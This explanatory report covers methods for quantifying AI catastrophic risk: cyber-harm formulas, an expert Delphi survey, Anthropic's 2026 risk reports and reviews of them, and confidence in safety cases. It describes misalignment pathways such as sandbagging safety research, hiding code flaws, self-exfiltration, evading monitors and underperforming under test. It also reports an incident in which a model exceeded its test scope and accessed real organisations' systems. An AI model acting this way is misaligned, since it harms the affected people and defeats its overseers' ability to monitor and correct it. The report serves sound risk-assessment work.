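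The formula also fits poorly with the threshold they propose, which would require extra safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all. By their figures, a model that never completed it would still add $49.9 billion of harm, nearly all from phishing, fraud and other common crimes that the test does not measure. They accept this and say the threshold does not depend on the dollar estimates. But a company that used those estimates to choose safeguards would put most of its effort into preventing common crime, and the split between common crime and elite attacks was their own modelling choice.

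The calculation counts only additional attacks, which lowers the total by assuming that existing criminals gain nothing from AI. If the success rate of phishing attempts that would happen anyway also rose from 10% to 12%, the harm would grow by $16 billion. The calculation also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, which raises the total. If better defences cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from common crime, the total for public access would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

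### No dollar figure for biology or AI research

Anterola and colleagues tried the same formula on biological weapons and concluded that there was too little evidence to calculate a number. Cybercrime happens constantly, so analysts can check at least some estimates against records. The frequency of sophisticated biological attacks is effectively zero, there are no observations of how often attackers complete every stage, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

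These models could still describe the structure of an attack. An attacker has to complete several stages, some of which depend mainly on information and others on materials and practical skill. If one practical stage has a 1% chance of success, the whole attack cannot have more than a 1% chance, however much AI helps with the planning. That limit rises if there are several ways to complete the stage. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give about a 9.6% chance that at least one works. Automated laboratories may also make the practical stages easier.

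Existing tests are inconclusive. In Anthropic's trials, one model raised experts' scores on written protocols 1.82-fold and a later one raised them 1.97-fold, just short of the company's 2-fold warning level. The next model seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and a model may underperform if it detects that it is being tested.

For automated AI research, they based their proposed threshold on the speed of progress rather than on harm. AI that speeds up its own development could worsen many other risks, but it has no single path to a specific harm. The threshold is progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months, measured with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161 on this index, 16 points above a model that Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier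 trend of 16.4, so progress had not reached the threshold.

That ratio may be a useful warning, but it cannot be added to $67.9 billion. A safeguard that reduced the danger from automated research would score zero on the cyber scale, even if it were the most important thing a company could do.

### Asking 272 experts about mitigation

Expert surveys can cover dangers that have no detailed model. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated the risks they knew about, from a list of 24, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible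 to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

They did this for one future in which organisations and governments carry on as they are, and another in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for three of the risks.

| Risk | No new mitigation | With pragmatic mitigation |
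|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The number of risks with a probability of at least 10% was 18 of 24 without new mitigation and five with it. Even with new mitigation, no risk fell below 5%. These probabilities cannot be added because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a weapon could count under either of the first two. The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may be more willing to answer this kind of survey.

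Nobody knows which intervention would produce the 9-point fall for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigation short, so one expert may have imagined better monitoring by developers and another an international treaty. The fall also doesn't convert into a single dollar value. The catastrophic level covers losses from $100 billion to $10 trillion or more, so even if every catastrophe were purely financial, a 9-point fall could be worth $9 billion or $900 billion.

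Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study of how well individual mitigations work. The benefit of each mitigation depends on what else is in place, so a full comparison of four mitigations would need 16 scenarios instead of two.

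## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

The experts in the Delphi study, most of them from outside the companies that build AI, judged AI as a whole. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the company's own models with its safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk, has required it to publish a report every three to six months since 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) says on its website that these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the overall ratings so far have been words such as "low".

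### What the policy requires

By July the company had revised the policy four times. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires each report to cover every publicly released model, plus any internal model whose risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports. For each kind of threat, the company must describe what its models can do, how they behave and which safeguards it uses, then assess the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. An outside review is compulsory if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, asks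 for one.

The first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, focused mainly on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and rated four threats.

| Threat | Main safeguards | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Internal monitoring, security, audits for dangerous goals | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up technology dangerously | Tests of research ability, checks for dangerous goals | Very low |
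| Small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Classifiers, fixing jailbreaks, vetting of exempt users, security for the weights | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make new ones | Tests of the models' abilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The table puts very different threats, and all four kinds of intervention, on one verbal scale. Anthropic also considers two baselines: how much its models add to the risk from other developers, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A government would care more about the second figure, as it would with the uplift model.

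The second report, published on 14 August, is 186 pages long. It covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons as of 15 July. The misalignment section focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased internal model that is slightly more capable overall. It also contains the company's most explicit attempt to break risk into parts.

### From total harm to three factors

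Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 defines the risk from misalignment as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards. The harm must come from a misaligned computation that can influence what the model does, not from an honest mistake. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person with full understanding would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model.

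Anthropic lists eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. A model might do deliberately poor work on safety research, for instance, hide flaws in code that would help a later model, or copy itself to outside computers. Harm through these eight is "covered" and harm through any other route is uncovered. Misalignment is engineered if a person or an AI system planted it on purpose, and natural otherwise. The total is then:

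**risk = natural misalignment on covered pathways + natural misalignment on uncovered pathways + engineered misalignment**

Within the covered part, misalignment is "known" if the company has reason to think it probably exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss.

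**covered risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent**

Each of these terms is a product:

**term = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm not prevented**

Eight numbered claims support the argument. Claims 2 to 6 rate the covered terms as follows.

| Misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
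| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Claims 7 and 8 rate the risk from uncovered pathways and from engineered misalignment as low.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi calls the breakdown an accounting identity, true by definition but of doubtful use because nobody knows how to add up the harm from individual computations. The basic formula for expected harm is also true by definition, but it is useful because it shows which quantities to estimate, and Anthropic's version does the same for misalignment. For example, a critic who accepts that the company would catch most misbehaviour can still dispute how likely the misbehaviour is.

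Claim 7 is harder to defend. Anthropic's argument is largely that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and has an answer for each pathway. thezvi objects that dangers a company has already prepared for are not representative of the ones that will surprise it. Nuclear risk assessments have the same weakness, but engineers can learn what they missed from decades of reactor operation.

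### Where each intervention enters

Training should mainly lower the probability that misalignment exists. It could also make known misalignment less harmful, for example by turning a tendency to sabotage difficult tasks into a tendency to give up on them.

An alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits for misaligned behaviour, gives evidence about the probability. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $1 billion of harm, and monitoring would prevent half of that harm. The expected harm is 0.1 × $1 billion × 0.5 = $50 million. If an assessment would find the flaw 80% of the time and retraining would then remove it, the expected harm falls to $10 million. If the company would release the model unchanged even after finding the flaw, the expected harm stays at $50 million, and the finding only moves that harm from an "unknown" term to the "known" one.

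Monitoring and response lower the fraction of harm not prevented, and neither can prevent much harm without the other. Claim 5 has separate arguments for several situations. For reversible harm inside Anthropic, the argument is that a misaligned model would probably have to make many attempts, many of these would happen in monitored places, the monitors would detect at least one, and the company would then stop the harm. If each attempt independently has a 25% chance of happening in a monitored place and being recognised, the chance of discovering at least one of ten attempts is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%.

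This argument works less well for irreversible harm, since the company may not get a chance to respond. Anthropic handles that case separately, along with deliberately poor research work and harm through customers' use of its models. It considers customers' use less likely than its own use to lead to catastrophe, but considers such a catastrophe only "somewhat likely" to be prevented.

An access control could lower either the second factor or the third, depending on whether the analyst counts it as a limit on the model or as a safeguard. A model without permission to change important code can do less harm, and code review may catch a dangerous change before it takes effect. An analyst who counts the same control under both factors would credit it twice.

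### The claim that supports the others

Claim 1 has more influence than any other claim, although it does not rate any factor. The claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. In Anthropic's tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing the reasoning down, at leaving important thoughts out of their written reasoning, and at disguising what they did or misbehaving only at chosen moments.

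If Claim 1 is true, a clean assessment is good evidence that a model has no pervasive misalignment, and monitors are more likely to notice misbehaviour later. If it is false, a model could pass the assessment and then avoid the monitors, so the 25% chance of discovery in the example might be close to zero for every attempt. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail, and lists as a limitation that covert capabilities may be stronger than it expects. Strong covert capabilities would therefore be a common cause of failure, like those at chemical plants.

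This also affects the calculation. Suppose pervasive misalignment would cause $100 billion of harm and there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false.

| | Probability of misalignment | Fraction not prevented | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 true | 1% | 20% | $0.2 billion |
| Claim 1 false | 10% | 90% | $9 billion |

Averaging the two cases gives 0.9 × $0.2 billion + 0.1 × $9 billion = $1.08 billion. An analyst who averages each factor separately gets a probability of 1.9% and an unprevented fraction of 27%, and so an expected harm of only $0.51 billion. That is less than half the correct figure, because both factors are worse when Claim 1 is false. That unlikely case accounts for more than 80% of the expected harm.

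thezvi makes a similar objection to Claim 6. If a model has pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not found, the company's checks have already failed, so it should be less confident that its other safeguards will work. Anthropic says only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe in this case, and relies mainly on the case being improbable.

### What "low" can mean

The terms for unknown misalignment show most clearly why it is hard to give a number. Unlike jailbreaks that get past a classifier, flaws that a company has not found cannot be counted, and there is no record of past catastrophes from misaligned models to use instead. Any number would therefore depend on many judgements and only a few measurements.

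*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The February report used almost the same words for Opus 4.6. A reader could not tell from these ratings whether the risk had halved or doubled in between.

In August Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low", although none of the listed factors had clearly increased. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In one, which AISI disclosed on 4 August, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*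 (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic had not yet reviewed these transcripts when it published the August report.

The company therefore adjusted the total for general uncertainty, not any single term in the breakdown. That may have been sensible, but it means an intervention can't undo the adjustment by lowering a particular term. Because engineered misalignment was rated "low", the total could also hardly be "very low", whatever the other terms were. The change in definition makes comparison with February even harder, because the sabotage threat in February had included inadvertent harm.

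Two "low" terms can be added only if "low" stands for a range of probabilities. Suppose it means a chance of catastrophe between 1 and 10 in 1,000. Two low terms then add up to between 2 and 20 in 1,000, so their sum may or may not be low. Anthropic's total has five terms, three covered and two others. If each were 3 in 1,000, all five would be low, but the total would be 15 in 1,000, which is above the low range.

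Multiplying the ratings is worse, because they describe different quantities. If a safeguard lets through 10% of the harm, the fraction unprevented is fairly low, but few people would call a 10% chance of catastrophe low. The known term multiplies a high probability by a low harm and a low fraction unprevented, and those ratings alone don't determine whether the product is low.

The ratings also don't show how much a single intervention reduces risk. With the same invented ranges, a better monitor that cuts one risk from 8 to 4 in 1,000 leaves the rating at "low", while a minor training change that cuts another risk from 1.1 to 0.9 in 1,000 improves the rating to "very low". A company that chose between them by their effect on the rating would choose the training change, even though the monitor reduces risk by 20 times as much.

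There is still a good case for verbal ratings. They don't encourage readers to treat a guess as a measurement, as the Department of Homeland Security did with its 31.06% fall in vulnerability. They direct attention to the claims behind them, which outsiders can examine one at a time. A coarse answer is enough for some decisions, because the exact size of a risk doesn't matter if it is far below any limit that would stop a release. A verbal rating can also account for a doubt that fits none of the listed factors. For example, thezvi disputed several of the claims but agreed with the final "low", partly because the whole analysis might be mistaken.

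However, many people would call the risk of human extinction "very low" whether it was one microdoom or a hundred. The February report concludes that Anthropic's work passes a "societal cost-benefit test", but a reader cannot weigh the benefits against a risk that might differ a hundredfold.

Verbal ratings can also hide disagreement within a company. An instance of Mythos 5 with access to internal discussions reviewed the August draft and wrote that the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested". If one senior employee meant 1 in 1,000 by "low" and another meant 1 in 50, readers could not tell from the final rating.

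A range for each word would remove much of this ambiguity without implying great precision. Anthropic already reasons in proportions. In a footnote to the February report, it explains that sabotage which makes a global catastrophe 50% more likely has about half the expected harm of the catastrophe itself. Ranges would let readers add the terms and check the cost-benefit argument. They would not solve the problem with Claim 1, because someone would still have to estimate how the factors change together.

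### Eleven months without classifiers

The August report also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could learn of a dangerous exchange without checking the raw transcripts.

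Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated people who wanted to misuse the models. Most contractors could also hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job testing its models.

A classifier's test score describes only its efficacy, the share of harm it prevents where it operates. Its effect also depends on coverage, the share of relevant activity to which the company actually applies it:

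**share of harm averted = efficacy × coverage**

In Anthropic's earlier test, its classifiers cut successful jailbreaks by about 95%. If that figure applied to biological misuse, the classifiers would have averted 0.95 × 0 = 0% of the harm on the contractor platforms. Their effect across all of Anthropic's services depends on what share of dangerous attempts took place on those platforms. This example assumes 10%.

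| | Efficacy | Coverage | Harm averted | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 95% | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| With the gap | 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| Better classifier, same gap | 99% | 90% | 89.1% | 10.9% |

The gap nearly triples the remaining harm. Closing it prevents considerably more harm than cutting the classifier's errors by 80%, but only the second change would improve the test score.

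Coverage has to count dangerous attempts, which may be distributed differently from ordinary traffic. If contractors produced 1% of all exchanges but people planning attacks had heard about the missing filter, most of the dangerous attempts might have been in that 1%. Coverage therefore depends on how secret a gap is as well as how large it is.

After discovering the problem, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had written on the platforms in those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety testing. According to The Next Web, the staff found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the problem raised real-world risk.

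That is fairly good evidence about what happened, although the search could have missed something. It is weaker evidence about the risk at the time, because a platform can be open to attack for eleven months without being attacked. Anthropic retrospectively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low" because the first report had not considered the contractor platforms at all. It also said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps existed. In a separate incident, some contractors gained unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks without the biological classifiers.

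A later investigation also had a coverage problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which a configuration error connected models to the real internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. An initial scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged, but found no more cases of similar severity.

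Monitoring claims in a risk report need the same check. Claim 5 depends partly on how much of a model's activity is covered by monitoring. A list of monitored systems is not enough to establish that, so the company also has to look for systems missing from the list.

### METR's reviews

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the section on automated research in the February report. Anthropic had judged that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR agreed with this judgment but found that the report did not adequately support it.

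Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey about use of the model inside Anthropic. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly worded. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such questions unreliably. In its summary, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also made a more basic objection, that Anthropic's argument overlooked how AI could speed up research dangerously before it could automate all of it.

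METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A rating can therefore be right even when the argument for it is weak, so confidence in a safety argument needs to be measured separately. METR recommended larger surveys with more precise answers, and other evidence that might give earlier warning.

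Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR wrote a second version of its review to account for them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating. METR expected the public report to include changes like these but advised readers to use the original review, which assessed the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

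By August, Anthropic was also reporting on how AI sped up its research without fully automating it. It said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code in its main products and that its research had become significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. One way its models could cross the policy's threshold for automated research is by doubling the overall pace of AI progress. In April the company had clarified that this means progress in what AI can do, because doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of that progress.

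Outside reviewers had very different access to the evidence behind the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic requested no redactions, and the METR reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the section on automated research, METR also received extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which the word "low" does not convey.

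## Putting a number on confidence in a safety case

METR accepted Anthropic's February rating of the risk from automated research but not the argument for it. The size of a risk is separate from how far to trust the reasoning behind the estimate, but the two are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as probabilities. If the claim in a safety case is that the chance of a catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000 a year, confidence is the probability that this claim is true.

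Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain confidence using a weather forecaster's record. If one in 20 forecasts of "sunny all day tomorrow" has turned out wrong, listeners can be 95% confident in the next one. A developer can also be more confident in a weaker claim, such as that harm from cyber misuse has at most a 1% chance of exceeding some limit, than in the claim that there is no cyber risk at all.

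Aviation depends on confidence of this kind because testing alone cannot establish that a passenger jet is safe enough. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the required rate at no more than one critical failure in a billion hours, which would take about 115,000 years of testing to confirm. If a system has run for some time without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, there is only about an even chance that it will run for as long again. If they were already 95% confident that it had no critical faults, they can expect it to run for about ten times as long. What engineers can conclude from the same test record therefore depends heavily on how good the safety argument was beforehand.

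### An argument that a model cannot help hackers

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out Bloomfield and Rushby's method of the same name for building and judging such arguments. The developer first builds an argument in which evidence supports specific claims, and those claims together imply the main claim. Critics then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The developer has to answer each defeater or show that the remaining doubt is negligible. Probabilities are assigned only after all the defeaters have been dealt with in this way.

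Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a published template for arguing that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template splits this claim in two: the model would not give attackers significant help with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and it poses no risk of novel ones. Nobody can test a model on kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so the second half relies on spotting them after release. Barrett and colleagues filled in the details with an imaginary company that promises to take its model offline within seven days of a novel attack. That promise rests on three subclaims:

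- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection.
- The company takes the model offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false.

The days add up to seven only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to record conditions like this as "side-claims". The evidence for the third subclaim is a successful rehearsal of the shutdown, with a side-claim that the rehearsal resembled a real emergency. One defeater is that the company might not follow its own protocol under pressure. The rehearsal would still have succeeded, but it would be much weaker evidence of what executives would do when a shutdown cost them money.

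Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely such doubts were to be justified by running a Delphi study of up to five rounds in which a language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all 50 experts. The simulated experts gave a 67% chance that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down, and a 69% chance that serious attacks stay undisclosed. Over ten runs, the answers for each defeater typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points. That makes the process repeatable, but 50 copies of one model may all make the same mistake. The simulated panel was better calibrated than a public forecasting site on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, but the questions about defeaters have no known answers to check against.

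### From three subclaims to one figure

For the seven-day promise itself, Barrett and colleagues assumed probabilities for illustration. After discounts for the side-claims, their confidence in the three subclaims was 48%, 81% and 56%. They combined these in two ways. Multiplying them gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%. Adding up the doubts (52%, 19% and 44%) gives 115%, which is more than 100%, so the lowest possible confidence is zero.

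No one would release a model based on either result. This small part of the argument has seven inputs (three judgements of evidence and four side-claims), and each would have to be about 99.3% certain for confidence in this part to reach 95%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about future behaviour, and a full safety case has many more inputs. They conclude that putting a number on confidence is difficult, but that trying to do so can improve the argument.

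Confidence in a safety case falls quickly as the number of subclaims it depends on grows, even when each one looks strong. If ten independent subclaims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the subclaims are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

| How the doubts about ten subclaims are related | Confidence that all ten are true |
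|---|---|
| No two subclaims are ever false together | 50% |
| Independent | 60% |
| Half of each doubt comes from one shared cause | 75% |
| All ten are true or false together | 95% |

An argument of this form fails if any subclaim is false, so it is more likely to hold when errors in the subclaims occur together than when they are spread out. A shared cause of error therefore raises confidence in the argument. It has the opposite effect at a chemical plant, where only one layer needs to work and the danger is that all of them fail at once. The 50% comes from adding the doubts, so confidence is at least that high however the doubts are related.

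Multiplying the confidence in each subclaim also penalises thoroughness. A vague argument with three subclaims at 95% scores 86%, while a careful one with ten scores 60%. Giving smaller subclaims higher figures partly corrects this. If someone splits a 95% claim into two equally doubtful, independent halves, each half should get about 97.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either method for general use, because subclaims can support a conclusion in different ways. For example, two subclaims may be alternative reasons to believe the same thing. Testing might give 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code might give 90%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the time, so combined confidence rises to 99.5%. But if the assessor is only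 90% sure that testing and analysis are different enough, combined confidence falls to about 90%, less than testing alone seemed to provide.

In another of their examples, three subclaims have confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%. Combined confidence is 55% if the assessor adds up the doubts, 61% if the subclaims are independent and all three must hold, and 99.7% if they are independent reasons for the same conclusion. An assessor who misreads the structure of the argument can therefore make a larger error than one who misjudges the subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby found that multiplication was correct for the seven-day promise, because each step follows the one before and they read the later figures as the chance of success if the earlier steps have worked.

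### What a doubtful argument does to risk

Confidence affects a decision because the risk may be much higher if the argument is wrong:

**risk = confidence × risk if the argument is sound + (1 − confidence) × risk if it is not**

Suppose the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 if the safety case's argument is sound and 1 in 10 if it is not. With 90% confidence that the argument is sound, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1.0%, which is about 100 times the figure in the safety case. The last column of the table shows the effect of better safeguards that cut the risk under a sound argument by a factor of ten.

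| Confidence | Sound argument means 1 in 10,000 | Sound argument means 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 99.9% | 0.020% | 0.011% |

At 90% confidence, the better safeguards make almost no difference, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The company would reduce the risk more with a safeguard that still works if the argument is wrong.

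*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when scientists consider a catastrophe extremely unlikely, the overall risk can depend mostly on the chance that their argument is flawed. If a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, and the report's own figure contributes almost nothing to it.

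One of their cases is a 1999 analysis of whether a particle collider in New York State could create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. It put the risk below two in a billion a year. The analysis had around 30 steps, and an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong. The analysis did contain an error. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The collider had run for five years before two researchers, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, noticed the error. The flawed argument had still reached a true conclusion, since their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion a year.

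Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. They apply the same reasoning to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's one-in-a-billion figure should stand, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

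The least well-supported input is the risk if the argument is unsound, which can't be estimated from the argument itself. If that risk were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, the total at 90% confidence would be 0.019% instead of 1.0%. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to use for particle colliders. A second, independent argument helps because the safety case fails only if both arguments do. Physicists who studied whether a later collider could produce dangerous black holes argued that any black holes would evaporate. They also argued that black holes would probably lose their electric charge only if they could evaporate, and that stable ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

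### Why a passed test is not risk averted

Evaluations can change confidence in a safety argument, so it is easy to give them too much credit. Suppose the company with 90% confidence and a risk of 1.009% tests its model. The model always passes if the safety argument is sound, and passes half the time if it is unsound. The chance of a pass is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. A pass raises confidence to 0.9 ÷ 0.95, or 94.7%, and lowers the assessed risk to 0.536%. A fail shows that the argument is unsound and raises the assessed risk to 10%.

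**Before the test: 0.90 × 0.01% + 0.10 × 10% = 1.009%**

**Average after the test: 0.95 × 0.536% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.009%**

The two lines agree whatever pass rates we choose, because the test sorts the risk into two groups without removing any. Any catastrophe must involve either a model that passed or a model that failed, so the two groups together contain exactly the original risk.

After a pass, 0.536% is the right figure for deciding whether to release the model, but the fall of 0.473 percentage points is not harm prevented. A company that recorded it as harm prevented after every pass, and recorded nothing after a fail, would credit the test with 0.45 points on average even if it released the model every time. A monitor that halved the risk in every case would leave almost the same figure, 0.505%, but unlike the pass, it would make people safer.

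If the company cancels the release if the model fails the test, the expected risk falls to 0.95 × 0.536%, or about 0.51%, so the test averts about 0.5 percentage points of risk. All of that reduction comes from the 5% of cases in which the model fails, just as the value of a medical test comes from the patients whose treatment it changes.

An example from Bloomfield and Rushby follows the same pattern. They model a program that is 98.5% likely to be correct before testing. Passing the test raises this to 99.5%, and failing lowers it to 59.2%. Passing is about 97.6% likely, so the average after testing is still 98.5%. The test is rather weak, since an incorrect program passes it 33% of the time, mainly because the standard for judging the program's output is unreliable. Checking beforehand that the specification is easy to test reduces that rate to 13%.

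### Objections from safety engineers

Many safety engineers distrust numerical estimates of confidence. Barrett and colleagues report that, of 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce a complicated piece of evidence to a single number.

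Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence in a safety case and found that they could give absurd results. One method based confidence that a system was safe partly on confidence that its list of hazards was complete. When they cut confidence in the list from 85% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. In other examples, 19 strong subclaims outweighed one that was almost certainly false.

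Bloomfield and Rushby answer that Assurance 2.0 would reject such arguments as unsound before calculating anything, and that their formula would in any case give 0.009% for the incomplete list. This deals with the examples, but it relies heavily on a yes-or-no judgement about soundness, and someone still has to decide how doubtful a subclaim can be before the argument fails. A subclaim at 48%, like the one about detecting attacks, would surely fail. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives no confidence figure for its own example of an AI safety case because the case is still too immature for the method.

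Another complaint is that quantifying confidence takes too much effort. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that assessing an argument with about 350 parts would take 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. That is little work for a major release, but the estimate assumes five minutes for each piece of evidence. At an hour each, the quickest method would take more than 130 hours.

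Putting a number on confidence in a safety case may be worthwhile even if nobody uses the number. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months assessing Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The two who weighed the evidence formally found that the process made them examine it from several angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful". Searching for counterexamples was more productive. DeepMind had argued that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm. The reviewers pointed to Knight Capital, a trading firm that, without any stealth, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty code.

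Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute figures and use them mainly to compare arguments or find weak points. They acknowledge that relying on numbers can suppress judgement, as when NASA managers trusted low risk estimates before the Challenger disaster despite their engineers' concerns. Words can also mislead, as they did before the Bay of Pigs invasion, when American officials had different ideas of what a "fair chance" of success meant.

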